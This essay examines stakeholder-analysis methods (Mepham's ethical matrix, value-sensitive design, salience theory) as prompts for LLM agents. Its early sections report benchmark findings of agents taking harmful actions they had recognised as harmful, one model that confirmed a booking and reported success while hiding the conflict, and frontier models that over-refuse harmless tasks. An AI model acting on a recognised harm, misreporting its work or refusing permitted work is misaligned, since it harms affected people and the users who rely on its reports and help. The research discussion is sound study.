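# The ethical matrix, value-sensitive design and stakeholder salience as templates for AI agent prompts

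## Three tools for asking who is affected, and why an agent might use them

The ethical matrix, value-sensitive design and stakeholder salience theory are methods for working out whom a decision affects and how. The ethical matrix comes from bioethics, value-sensitive design from the study of technology, and salience theory from management research. All three deal with stakeholders, meaning the people, groups or other beings that an action affects or that can affect it. Their inventors designed them for people to use, but the core questions of each method are short enough to include in an AI system's instructions. Developers have a reason to try this because some AI systems now act on people's behalf.

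A language model produces text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mail client, a file system or a booking site, and given a task. The model reads the instruction and the last tool's output, then writes its next action. The surrounding software carries out that action and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. Instructions rarely cover every detail, so the agent has to fill gaps, and developers want it to. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes rules under which an agent should supply missing details itself while controlling its real-world side effects.

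A reflection step is text that a developer makes the agent write about a planned action before the software carries it out. It can be a single question ("is this safe?") or a form with several headings. The three methods could each supply the content of that form.

### An agent that predicts correctly and does harm

The following invented case will serve as the example throughout. A clinic's office agent is told to archive the contacts of 400 patients who have not visited in 24 months, to save messaging costs. Archiving a contact also stops that patient's reminders. The clinic's records show that 37 of the 400 patients are due for a follow-up test. Before acting, the agent correctly writes down that the contacts will move to the archive and the reminders will stop. It then archives all 400 contacts.

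The forecast was fine, but "the reminders will stop" describes both the saving the clinic wanted and a test that 37 people may now miss. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to work out which patients the event affects and how, and just listing outcomes doesn't require that.

It is not obvious what kind of mistake this is. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, separates misreading what the user wants from understanding the task and executing it badly. The clinic's agent executed the task perfectly. Whether it misread the task depends on what the office manager would have said about the 37 patients if anyone had brought them up. OpenAI advises asking a clarifying question in doubtful cases, but this helps only if the agent has noticed that there is something to ask about. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses the term "harmful success"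 for cases in which an agent completes a harmless task but causes unintended damage along the way. The completed task may reassure the user, so the damage goes unnoticed.

The closest published match to the clinic is a set of 600 office tasks in *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), built for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one task, a colleague asks the assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. Her client record shows that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and the session page lists a hot tub at 40 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself, and no page carries a warning. Ten configurations of general-purpose models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, took the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, although they had opened the page with the decisive fact about the person at least 99.3% of the time. When the user's instruction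 included one sentence stating the hazard, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did far better, with none of their five configurations above 3.6%. But three of the five failed to finish at least a third of the harmless versions of the same tasks, so excessive caution is now their bigger problem.

In the harmful runs, the agent may never connect the fact about the person with the action, or it may make the connection and go ahead anyway. These two failures call for different remedies, and Zhou and colleagues found both. Without a reasoning mode (in which the model writes out its thinking before it answers), one DeepSeek model never mentioned the fact about the person in 98.8% of its harmful runs. With reasoning switched on, models that were shown the same pages and asked whether to proceed answered "stop" on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks, and 81% to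 89% of the harms they committed were ones they had answered "stop" to. In more than four fifths of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek version noted the conflict in its reasoning, confirmed the booking, and reported success without telling the user.

So some failures happen because the agent did not notice the harm, but in others it recognised the harm and acted anyway. In *ManagerBench* (2025), a benchmark of managerial choices, models rated harm much as people did, yet many still picked the harmful option to reach their operational goal. In *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause inside three open-weight models. They presented the same scenario once as a verdict (allow or block) and once as a choice between tool calls, then altered the models' internal activations. At the standard strength, changes that pushed the verdict strongly towards "block" had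 only 1% to 4% as much effect on the choice of action as changes aimed at the action itself. The models were fairly small and the researchers scored preferences among fixed options, so the percentages may not carry over to a frontier agent at work. The results do offer a mechanism for what Zhou and colleagues observed from outside the models, and a reason not to expect too much of self-critique on its own.

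Zhou and colleagues tried two simple ways of getting a DeepSeek model to reflect before acting. The first was one sentence in the standing instructions, telling the agent to check the screen before acting for anything that made the action unsafe. Harmful actions fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with it, though the agent finished a few percentage points fewer of the harmless tasks. That is a large drop for one sentence, but the same model reached 7.4% and 2.1% when the user named the hazard. The second was a reflection step in the strict sense, in which the agent had to answer, at the last page before the booking, whether the action should go ahead as it stood. This lowered harmful bookings by only 5.3 points without reasoning and 11.5 with it. The agent answered "stop" in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the page in front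 of it, but in only 2% to 14% when it had read that fact in an email several screens earlier.

These numbers are the best evidence for the three methods, though they are indirect. Telling an agent to look for danger in general helps somewhat. Naming the danger helps enormously, but a user who can name it hardly needs the agent to find it. Questions about whom an action affects and what each person needs are more specific than a general warning but don't require the user to know the danger. They might also prompt the agent to return to facts it has passed over. Zhou and colleagues did not test such questions, so this remains a hypothesis.

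Better forecasting looks less promising. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a second model that predicted the consequences of each planned action. When consulting it was optional, safety scores on digital office work fell for two of the four models and rose for the other two. When the predictions could block an action, scores rose for all four, but the agents used about six times as much computing. For one model, the researchers then replaced the forecasts with the actual results of running each action in a sealed copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, against 85.1 with the ordinary forecasts. Feedback with irrelevant content scored higher than either, though the agent finished much less of its work. Some of the benefit evidently comes from the interruption rather than the content of the feedback.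 A claim that a stakeholder prompt made an agent safer therefore needs a comparison with a prompt of similar length and irrelevant content.

### Where the three methods come from

Ben Mepham, a bioethicist at the University of Nottingham, introduced the ethical matrix in 1996 for judging new food and farming technologies. Mepham (2010), in *The Ethical Matrix as a Tool in Policy Interventions*, says its main aim is to help non-philosophers reach well-considered ethical judgements. The matrix is a table of affected groups against ethical principles, which helps users work out what matters to each group. Teachers, policy-makers and groups of citizens have used it. Users disagree about who may use it. Mepham reads one critic, Ellen-Marie Forsberg, as holding that the only valid use is in deliberation among a wide range of stakeholder representatives. On that view, an agent that works through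 the matrix alone is misusing it. Mepham values such deliberation but points to its cost and the difficulty of choosing representative participants, and he sees nothing wrong with officials working through the table themselves.

The columns of the table come from principlism, which reasons from a handful of widely shared principles instead of a single master theory. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, two American medical ethicists, developed it for doctors and nurses in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979. Their four principles are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mepham's matrix has three, because wellbeing covers both benefit and harm. The Food Ethics Council's *Ethical Matrix*, a guide from the British body of which Mepham was a member, traces each of the three to a philosophical tradition and explains why none is enough by itself. Wellbeing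 comes from utilitarianism, which adds up benefits and harms and can justify gross inequality. Autonomy comes from Kant, who left no rule for ranking conflicting duties. Justice as fairness comes from John Rawls, and people disagree about whether fair shares should follow need, ability or effort. The clinic illustrates the weakness of utilitarianism, because 37 missed reminders could disappear into a total that includes small savings on 400 contacts.

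Principlism handles such conflicts by treating its principles as prima facie, a notion that goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross. A prima facie principle binds unless a weightier one overrides it in the case at hand. The clinic has a good reason to cut its messaging bill, since money spent on people who have moved away is not spent on care, but patients with a test due have a claim to hear about it. For the 37 patients the claim to a reminder is plainly stronger, and for most of the other 363 the saving probably is. An overridden principle still counts, so the clinic would still have a reason to look for a cheaper way of reaching the 37. Principlism does not supply the weights, and Mepham leaves his users free to give a principle as much significance as they think right, including none. A person filling in the table can use their own judgement, but an agent has to get that judgement from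 its training or its instructions.

Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing value-sensitive design in the 1990s. The project's introduction, *About VSD*, describes it as theory and method for taking account of human values throughout the design of any technology. It is meant for designers, researchers and engineers. Its practical aids include a set of tokens for identifying stakeholders, even those a design has excluded, and the relations between them. Another aid, the Envisioning Cards, has helped designers explore how mobile phones might keep homeless young people safe. Designers consider both direct stakeholders, who use a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are affected without using it. At the clinic, the office manager uses the agent but the patients don't, so a designer who thought only about users would leave the patients out.

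Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood published their theory of stakeholder salience in 1997 for scholars trying to understand how firms behave. Salience is the degree to which managers give priority to a stakeholder's claim, and they traced it to the power, legitimacy and urgency that managers perceive. They asked whom managers attend to, which is a different sort of question from Mepham's or Friedman's, because a manager can attend to the wrong people and still confirm the theory. The clinic's manager sees the messaging bill every month, but the 37 patients don't know that anything has changed, so none of them will ring to complain. A prompt that told an agent to rank people by salience would turn a description of how managers behave into an instruction.

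### Two senses of "machine-executable"

Whether any of this can go into a prompt depends on which steps are machine-executable, meaning that a program or model can carry them out from inputs it has, and someone can check the output. This can mean only that the agent can fill in the form, naming the affected parties and writing something beside each, so that a simple program can confirm that no box is empty. It can also mean that the judgements in the boxes are sound. The clinic's agent could write "Patients: reminders stop. Impact: low, as these patients are inactive," which would complete the form with an unsound judgement.

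Models are very good at judging moral scenarios when the relevant facts have already been selected. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had six models and a group of non-experts respond to short, tidy scenarios from earlier studies, then asked 590 people to compare the answers. Every model did as well as the humans or better, including at picking out the morally relevant facts. But when the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant detail, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Office agents work in conditions much more like those of the second experiment.

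Those were models from early 2025, and newer ones seem steadier. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases, then asked again after adding emotional stories, stray details or old chat logs. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. Similarity between the lists from before and after the additions averaged 0.80 to 0.86, against 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. This is good evidence of robustness but weaker evidence of soundness, because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same generic answer every time would score perfectly. They also do not think that skill at analysing cases in text shows competence in practice.

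A related complaint is that current tests cannot establish moral competence, which takes more than plausible-sounding advice. A researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue this in a 2026 *Nature* paper, according to the university's account. People also dispute whether a language model could ever have moral competence in the full sense, with concern for others and responsibility for what it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping that question separate from the study of what models actually produce. Here, a "sound" answer is only one that identifies the people the action harms and no one else.

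That can be measured when a researcher has built the cases. Zhou and colleagues paired each harmful task with a harmless twin that differs in one fact, such as Mei's hot tub being at 32 °C instead of 40 °C. Models without a reasoning mode answered "stop" on 62% to 73% of the harmful tasks, but also on 38% to 44% of the twins. With reasoning, the rate on the twins fell to between 9% and 15%. A clinic has no such twins, so its manager would see a completed form with a warning and would have to open the records to learn whether the warning concerned the 37 patients or all 400.

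## How the ethical matrix works, and why its scores are not added up

Of the three methods, the ethical matrix looks most like a form an agent could fill in. *Ethical Matrix Manual* (Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues, 2006), a guide for committees, companies and public meetings, starts with a generic table for decisions about food and farming.

| Affected group | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
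| Producers | A satisfactory income and decent working conditions | Freedom to manage their own business | Trade laws that treat them fairly |
| Consumers | Food that is safe and acceptable to them | Choice | Food that they can afford |
| Treated organisms | Good welfare | Behavioural freedom | Respect for their intrinsic value |
| Biota | Conservation of wildlife | Protection of biodiversity | Sustainable use of nature |

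Treated organisms are the animals or crops to which people apply a technology, and the biota are the wild plants and animals around them. Each cell holds a specification, a statement of what one principle requires for one group.

The columns stand for utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Rawls's theory of justice. In *The role of food ethics in food policy*, Mepham (2000) connects the theories to ordinary wrongs. A person wounded by an attacker loses wellbeing, a person forbidden to practise her religion loses freedom, and a person convicted of somebody else's crime suffers an injustice. It would be hard to describe all three wrongs properly with a single column.

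Mepham concedes that some of the specifications look odd at first. A cow cannot be autonomous in Kant's sense, so he interprets its autonomy as behavioural freedom, such as the freedom to graze and mate. Fairness to a cow means respecting its intrinsic value by treating it as a sentient being and not only as a useful possession.

### Which groups get a row

A group gets a row only if it has ethical standing, meaning that its interests count for their own sake and not merely because they serve someone else's ends. A cow has standing, but a milking machine doesn't, even if a farmer cares a great deal about it. Individual people and farm animals usually have standing, but with wildlife, users of the matrix sometimes grant it only to collectives such as species or forests.

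The technology must also affect the group in a systematically different way from the groups in the other rows. Producers and consumers have separate rows because a change in farming usually affects people differently in those two roles, even though every dairy farmer is also a consumer.

People disagree about what has moral standing. The Food Ethics Council's rule is that if some people in a society believe that plants or ecosystems matter in their own right, the table should include them, and its users can agree later that a row was irrelevant. This makes sense because a group without a row may drop out of the discussion, whereas an unnecessary row only takes extra time. But time is limited, and each row adds three cells. In practice, users have usually managed with four rows.

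### A hormone that raises milk yield

Mepham's main worked example is bovine somatotrophin (bST), a genetically engineered version of a growth hormone that cows produce naturally. Farmers inject cows with it every two weeks and can expect about 12% to 15% more milk. Monsanto made it, and it was the first genetically engineered product that farmers used on animals.

The first step is specification, which means spelling out what each principle requires for a particular product, because the generic table is too abstract to apply directly. For consumers' autonomy, Mepham and colleagues expand "choice" into "democratic, informed choice", which includes clear labels, enough knowledge to choose wisely, and citizens' say in how their country farms. Mepham's 2000 paper asked for an "adequate" income for producers, but the manual changes this to "satisfactory" because "adequate" could mean barely enough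 to live on. A proposal that leaves farmers just above poverty would respect the earlier wording but infringe the later one.

Users then collect evidence for each cell. In the 2000 paper, Mepham marks every finding as respecting or infringing a principle, and one cell can hold both kinds. The cell for the cows' wellbeing has the most evidence, much of it from a 1999 European Commission report. The risk of mastitis, a painful inflammation of the udder, rose by 15% to 79% across studies. In the largest study, the number of older cows with foot disorders more than doubled. Some studies found pregnancy rates fell from 90% to 63% in cows that had calved once, and from 82% to 73% in those that had calved more often. At least 4% of cows had severe reactions at the injection site.

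Supporters of the hormone argued that farmers with smaller herds could give each cow more attention, and that in some circumstances a longer milking period would spare a cow the stress of calving every year, though few farmers milked for longer. They also argued that it would be inaccurate to blame the hormone itself for the disease figures, because cows that give more milk fall ill more often however the farmer raises the yield. Mepham reports that other scientists rejected this argument, and points out that it can't explain the reactions to the injections.

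The farmers' row is less clear. The US government forecast that by 1999 farmers who used bST would earn $3 more per cow a year, and those who didn't would earn $84 less. A later study of New York dairy farms found an average gain of $27 per cow from using it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These figures also bear on autonomy. American farmers were free to use the hormone, which counts as respect for their managerial freedom, but some may have felt they had to use it to stay in business. In the same cell, the European ban counts as an infringement of farmers' autonomy, even though 79% of British dairy farmers in one survey did not consider the hormone ethically acceptable.

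The evidence on consumer safety conflicts. The hormone raises the level in milk of a protein called IGF-1, which stimulates cells to divide. A joint committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization saw no appreciable risk, partly because the gut breaks the protein down. A later European Commission report found clear evidence that IGF-1 reaches receptors in the gut in an active form, and called for research into possible links with cancer. American shops sold milk from treated cows without a label. Farmers who avoided the hormone could label their milk, but at their own expense. There was no clear sign that milk had become cheaper, so the fairness cell for consumers hardly changed.

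The evidence about wildlife was mostly speculation. If each cow gives more milk, farmers need fewer cows, which produce less methane. But if the hormone encourages larger and more intensive farms, pollution becomes more concentrated and farmers may turn pasture over to a single crop. So a finished matrix contains measured disease rates, an unresolved argument about toxicology and some guesses, all in cells of the same size.

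### How two governments reached opposite decisions

The United States licensed bST, and according to BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, Monsanto began selling it there in February 1994. The European Union's committee on veterinary medicines had approved it in 1993, but agriculture ministers extended a moratorium on commercial use to the end of 1999.

In March 1999 the EU's scientific committee on animal health and welfare concluded that farmers should not use the hormone BST in dairy cows, according to *Committee votes for ban on BST* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The same month, a committee on public health warned of a potential risk to people, CORDIS reported in *BST-usage causes public health concern*. In October Reuters (1999) reported that the Commission wanted to renew the ban on animal welfare grounds. The Council of the European Union's *Council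 Decision of 17 December 1999 concerning the placing on the market* (1999), which is still in force, then banned the sale of the hormone for use in dairy cows "by any means whatsoever", in the words of EU Monitor's summary, *Decision 1999/879*.

Neither government presented its decision as a judgement about ethics. Mepham and colleagues reconstruct what each would probably say if asked for an ethical justification, since, as they put it, hardly anybody admits to acting unethically. Supporters of the American decision would cite farmers' freedom to innovate, the economic benefits to manufacturers and farmers, and cheaper milk if prices fell. They would have to maintain that the harm to cows is small or treatable and that the milk is safe. They would not regard lost jobs in dairying as an ethical issue, because competition always costs some people their jobs. Supporters of the European decision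 would cite pain and disease in cows, the doubts about IGF-1, the missing labels and the pressure on farmers. They might add that people who distrusted the milk would drink less of it and lose a valuable source of nutrients.

On the manual's account, the governments differed in how much importance they attached to the same evidence. That is true as far as it goes, but the evidence in Mepham's earlier paper points to at least two other differences. The two sides disagreed about facts, above all whether IGF-1 survives digestion. And the Commission's 1999 report concluded that animal welfare had apparently played no part in the American decision. If that is right, the American regulators were working without a row for cows, and it makes no sense to ask how much weight they gave it. (The report came from one party to the dispute, so it deserves some caution.)

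A matrix could have helped people tell these differences apart. Settling the question of IGF-1 would take laboratory work, but changing the American decision would take an argument for adding another row. The matrix doesn't show how to weigh a farmer's income against a cow's health, though, so two honest committees could fill in the cells the same way and still vote in opposite ways.

### Seven rows for the Norwegian fisheries

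Users can also change the table itself. In 1999 Norway's national committee for research ethics in science and technology began an ethical assessment of the country's fisheries for the year 2020, working with the fishermen's association and the Research Council of Norway. Matthias Kaiser and Ellen-Marie Forsberg describe the method in *Assessing fisheries* (2001). According to Mepham and colleagues, discussions with stakeholders, including fishermen and consumers, led to changes in the generic table.

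The Norwegian version has seven rows: fishermen, the fishing industry, other users of the sea and coast, society as a whole, consumers, future generations and the biosphere. Its columns use dignity instead of autonomy, and justice instead of fairness. The dignity column can include concerns that have little to do with freedom of choice, such as respect for fishing as an occupation and a hearing for the industry in negotiations. It also makes the row for future generations easier to fill in. People who don't exist yet can't choose anything, but the table can include their claim to know that earlier generations acted with respect for their welfare.

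It is less certain how much of this came from the participants. In his 2010 chapter, Mepham says that the organisers proposed the principles and the participants decided how to specify them. He warns that under this arrangement participants may ask only for what seems realistic in present conditions. He would rather start with ideals and consider practical constraints later.

The Norwegian version dropped the separate row for treated organisms. Fish now share a row with whole ecosystems, and no cell covers their freedom of behaviour or their value as individuals, as the generic table does for treated organisms. The table does require, under the biosphere's wellbeing, that fish and other animals should not suffer unnecessary pain. Schroeder and Palmer (2003) are therefore not quite fair when they complain, in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, the most thorough published critique,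 that the Norwegian version did not include fish as stakeholders.

Schroeder and Palmer conclude that users should not be free to fill in an empty table, because they may leave out a group, deliberately or not. They think the table should include animals and the environment by default, which can never speak for themselves. The Norwegian case supports them on fish but also shows a possible drawback of their rule, because the same freedom allowed the Norwegians to add future generations, which Schroeder and Palmer themselves recommended two years later. A developer writing a matrix into a prompt faces the same choice, and the safest course is probably to fix a minimum set of rows and let the agent add more.

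### From scores to a judgement

Once users have settled the rows and specifications, they record the proposal's expected effects in each cell. Mepham and colleagues call this step analysis and separate it from evaluation, in which users weigh the recorded impacts and reach a judgement.

The analysis usually compares the present situation with the one people expect if the technology goes ahead. The manual's example is a genetically modified crop that tolerates weedkiller. It might raise yields and profits and lower shop prices, but it might also reduce wildlife, eliminate farm jobs and threaten the certification of organic farmers. Many users score each cell from −2 to +2, with 0 for an insignificant impact. A modest rise in farmers' profits might get +1, and a decline in biodiversity −1. Some use a scale from −5 to +5, and others record only whether each impact is positive or negative, or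 just list the issues.

A score therefore measures change, and a positive score doesn't mean that the result is acceptable. If a shed has left most of its cows lame, a new floor that helps a few of them would earn a positive welfare score. Mepham warns that the present situation may be far from acceptable.

Plus and minus scores aren't equal opposites either, even within one cell. People often feel the duty not to harm more strongly than the duty to do good. The manual gives the example of bST, where many people think it much more important to avoid making cows ill than to improve their lives. This reflects the idea that acting and failing to act are not automatically equivalent in ethics. A Norwegian group studying genetically modified salmon therefore split the wellbeing column into benefits and harms. The lay participants' table for treated fish has "no benefit" in one cell and possible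 deformities in the other. Many entries have question marks, and none has a number.

In a scored workshop, each participant rates each cell on a five-option scale from "strongly infringe" to "strongly respect", or answers "don't know". The organisers can turn these answers into numbers for data analysis. Participants then look over all their scores and make an overall judgement rather than adding them up. Adding them up would be difficult partly because "don't know" has no number. Treating it as 0 would turn ignorance about IGF-1 into a finding that the milk has no significant effect on health.

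Mepham and colleagues call adding up the cells a "serious misuse" of the matrix. The numbers are only shorthand for "quite" and "very". Scores in different cells do not have equal weight, and people disagree about what the weights should be. Even with a perfect total, we could tell only which of two situations is better, and both might be much worse than a third that is not in the table.

Some invented scores show what can go wrong. Suppose a committee compares two proposals for dairy farms. Proposal A is a drug that raises milk yields and gives one cow in five a severe udder infection. Proposal B is a better barn design. Each cell below gives A's score and then B's.

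| A / B | Wellbeing | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | +2 / +1 | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Consumers | +1 / 0 | 0 / +1 | +1 / 0 |
| Cows | −2 / +1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Wildlife | +1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A's total is 4 and B's is 3, so A wins. The totals don't show that A makes a fifth of the herd seriously ill, or that B infringes nothing. The scale makes this worse because it stops at −2. If A killed the cows instead of infecting them, the score would be the same, and two "quite good" effects elsewhere in the table would cancel it.

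The obvious repair is to weight the cells. If the cows' wellbeing has weight *w* and every other cell has weight 1, A's total is 6 − 2*w* and B's is 2 + *w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 4/3. The committee chooses the drug if *w* is lower than that and the barn if it is higher. The decision now depends on whether a cow's health counts for more than one and a third times as much as, say, a farmer's managerial freedom. The committee still has to judge that, because nothing in the table settles it.

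The number of rows also acts as a weight. If the committee splits producers into farmers and dairy companies and gives both the same scores, A's lead grows from 4–3 to 7–4, although nothing has changed for the cows. The rule that each row must represent a group affected in its own way gives some protection against this. But slightly different scores would be enough to justify the split, and a company that wanted the drug approved would have an incentive to find such differences.

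Schroeder and Palmer give another, more philosophical reason not to add up the scores. The matrix takes its columns from rival theories so that none is favored in advance. If users fill in the cells with all the theories in mind but then choose the option with the highest total, they make the final decision as a utilitarian would, and the other columns only supply numbers for the calculation. Someone who thinks it is simply wrong to make animals ill for profit would reject this procedure, whatever the scores.

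The Food Ethics Council is just as firm, and says that if users applied the matrix mechanically by totalling its cells, "its limitations would be legion". A developer who wants a clear yes or no from a matrix prompt will still be tempted to ask for a total, because adding twelve numbers is the easiest step to automate and to check afterwards.

### Schroeder and Palmer on facts and weights

Schroeder and Palmer judge the matrix against the philosopher Kurt Baier's account of moral reasoning, in which people gather the relevant facts, weigh them, and then decide. They think the matrix is excellent for gathering facts. Cows are in the table by default, so someone has to ask what a hormone does to them. The columns also help people notice relevant facts. For example, breeders have selected turkeys so heavily that the birds can hardly mate naturally, and farms rely on artificial insemination.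 A strict utilitarian might see no loss of welfare in this and never raise it, but anyone who has to fill in a cell for behavioural freedom will raise it.

They think the matrix does not help with weighing facts. They test ways to add this step, using four facts about the hormone bST: treated cows suffer various ailments, farmers without ethical scruples make money, farmers with scruples lose money, and farmers with scruples may also feel forced to use it. Counting gives three infringements and one benefit, but ignores how serious each one is. They also consider ranking the principles, so that harm to people's autonomy always comes before harm to their wellbeing, which comes before harm to animals. But people would never agree on the order, and any order would favour one ethical theory over the rest. The only workable option they find is for stakeholders to discuss the facts and, if necessary,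 vote.

They also propose two changes to the table. One is a default row for future generations, for the same reason that animals and the environment have rows, which is that the decision affects them but they can't take part in it. This seems right, and Mepham partly did this in his 2010 chapter on obesity, where the row for members of society includes future generations.

Replacing justice with solidarity is harder to defend. Schroeder and Palmer argue that justice is ambiguous, since it can mean equal shares or shares according to merit. They also think that demands for justice can usually be derived from autonomy. For example, nobody can act freely without food, so respect for autonomy includes access to affordable food. Dropping justice would make room for virtue ethics, which judges character and has no column of its own in the matrix. In their example, a well-fed man who refuses to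 share with a starving one plainly lacks solidarity. Whether he is unjust depends on their history, because the starving man may once have been too lazy to work and stolen the other's food.

The example does show that the two ideas differ. But Schroeder and Palmer value the matrix for the questions it raises, and a user in a hurry may never derive fairness from autonomy, even if a careful philosopher could. The forecast that farmers who refused bST would lose $84 a cow raises an obvious question about who pays for a new technology, and a fairness column prompts everyone who fills in the table to consider it. Schroeder and Palmer acknowledge that solidarity has a problem too, because people tend to feel it for their own group. They hope that users would gradually extend it to strangers and animals, and they say that only trials would show whether the change is useful. Neither of their changes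 addresses weighing, which was their main complaint.

### Equal time and no clear route to a decision

Most people who have used the matrix in workshops like it, but they make similar complaints. In a British study of ways to clean up polluted land, over 85% of participants said that it had helped their discussions. Mepham and colleagues collected criticisms from participants, including that the matrix "devotes equal time to subjects which vary in importance", that it could miss important issues, and that it made it difficult to discuss any of them in depth. One participant asked how the group was supposed to reach a decision.

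The complaint about equal time is fair, because twelve boxes of the same size encourage users to spend the same effort on each. The manual does allow users to decide before they look at any impacts that animal welfare, say, is "very important", and a chair could then give it more time. Others prefer to leave all weighing until the end, and Mepham and colleagues see no reason to impose either order. But people who set weights early may later learn from the evidence that a cell they thought trivial matters most. For example, injection sites would probably have seemed minor before people read that at least 4% of cows had severe reactions.

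Mepham did not claim that the matrix would provide the decision the participant wanted. Mepham wrote in 2000 that it "does not adjudicate", because users have to exercise judgement within each cell and then decide how much the cells matter. The manual also says that the table cannot automatically lead to a unique course of action. The matrix therefore does not fail at its own task when it leaves the decision to its users. But the manual does describe it as a way to help decision-makers reach sound judgements, and someone who has filled in twelve cells and is no nearer to a judgement can reasonably say that it has not helped enough.

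In the 2010 chapter, Mepham tried to bring the matrix closer to policy by using two tables on obesity. One states ideals, such as a lower risk of obesity for the people most exposed to it. The other turns each ideal into a policy objective, such as regulation to reduce the production of fattening food. He admits that these still fall far short of policy recommendations. The tables help to set out conflicts between claims, but Mepham weighs the claims himself. For example, he argues that protecting children may justify overriding advertisers' commercial freedom because children are easily influenced and may stay obese for life.

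Mepham's 2000 paper gives a fuller account of how a committee reaches a decision, and the matrix is only a small part of it. The members use the matrix to organise the evidence, bring their different worldviews, and allow for what nobody knows. They will probably end up with several evaluations, each acceptable to its supporters, and then have to agree on a compromise because the government needs an answer. Mepham borrows from Rawls the idea that members should be people who can see both sides of a question, allow for their own bias and imagine other people's predicaments, and who have no stake in the result.

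That last requirement is difficult for a language-model agent. An agent gets its task from somebody who wants it done, and in experiments by Zhou and colleagues, agents often went ahead with an action even though the same model, when asked, had answered that the action should stop. An agent that fills in a matrix would be organising and judging the evidence while also trying to finish the job.

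## Direct and indirect stakeholders in value-sensitive design

People who use the ethical matrix start with a list of groups, whereas designers of a new computer system often start with only the people who will operate it. Value-sensitive design gives designers a way to find the other groups. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define direct stakeholders as the individuals or organisations that interact directly with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders as all other parties affected by its use. In their example of computerised medical records, designers often considered the hospitals, doctors, nurses and insurers who work with the records, but paid too little attention to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

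Because of the words "or its output", an insurer that never logs in but receives a printed summary is a direct stakeholder. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines indirect stakeholders slightly differently, as people who never or rarely use the system but are still affected by it. A patient who looks up her own record once a year is therefore a direct stakeholder under the earlier definition and probably an indirect one under the later. The difference matters little for medical records but more for agents, whose output can reach many people who never asked for it.

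### The people walking past the fountain

In one of its own projects, the group hoped that a view of nature would improve the health, mood and creativity of people working in offices without windows. Researchers pointed a high-definition camera at a public plaza with a fountain and showed the live picture on a large screen. In a laboratory test, they compared the screen with a real window and with a blank covering over the window. Early results showed that people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but when they looked for 30 seconds or more, the real window helped them recover better from mild stress.

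The camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza. These people got no benefit from the screens and didn't know they were on them. The researchers identified them as indirect stakeholders early on, then surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30 more in depth. More women than men were worried about privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and whether one person or millions would see it.

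The researchers also asked the office workers, whom they called "The Watchers", and the passers-by, "The Watched", some of the same questions. Among men, more of the passers-by than of the office workers were concerned about the display of people's images, but among women there was no difference. A study that consulted only the office workers, who used the screens, would therefore have underestimated how much the men outside minded, although it would have been about right for the women.

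### One person in several roles

The terms "direct" and "indirect" describe a stakeholder's role, so one person can be both. Friedman and her colleagues illustrate this with UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a region's land use and transport will develop over twenty years or more. A planner who runs the program is a direct stakeholder. If she also lives in the region, she is an indirect stakeholder too, because the roads that the planners build will affect her.

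Researchers can help people see a technology from the positions of both direct and indirect stakeholders. The 2017 survey by Friedman and colleagues describes a study of phone software that lets parents monitor their teenagers. Participants answered first as the parent of a monitored teenager, then as the parent of a teenager whose friend's parents use the software. The researchers also wrote a story about a father who secretly installs such a program on his son's phone. He learns a great deal about his son's best friend and wonders how he would feel if the friend's parents were watching his own son in the same way.

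Whether a stakeholder is direct or indirect also doesn't show how much power they have. Assembly-line workers may handle a system all day and have no control over how their employer uses it. And a group can be important to a design without using the product, as researchers found when they identified bus drivers as key indirect stakeholders of a phone application for passengers.

### Three kinds of investigation

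Designers identify stakeholders in the conceptual part of value-sensitive design, where they also work out which values are involved and what those values mean. A value here is something that people consider important in their lives, especially for ethical reasons. In empirical investigations, designers study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or observation. In technical investigations, they study how a technology's features support or hinder particular values, or they build something that supports those values better.

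A project on web cookies, the small files that websites store in a person's browser, shows how conceptual, empirical and technical investigations fit together. The researchers first drew on the ethics of research with human subjects to work out what informed consent requires: disclosure of likely harms and benefits, comprehension, freedom from coercion, competence, and a clear chance to accept or decline. They then found that two popular browsers had improved between 1995 and 1999 but still accepted all cookies by default and didn't tell users what harm or benefit a cookie might bring.

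The researchers next modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each new cookie, with third-party cookies in red. When they tested their designs with users, they found that their definition of consent was incomplete. People who are constantly asked to agree to trivial things may stop paying attention before an important request arrives, or may accept or refuse everything automatically. The researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, so the empirical work changed their concept of consent as well as the software.

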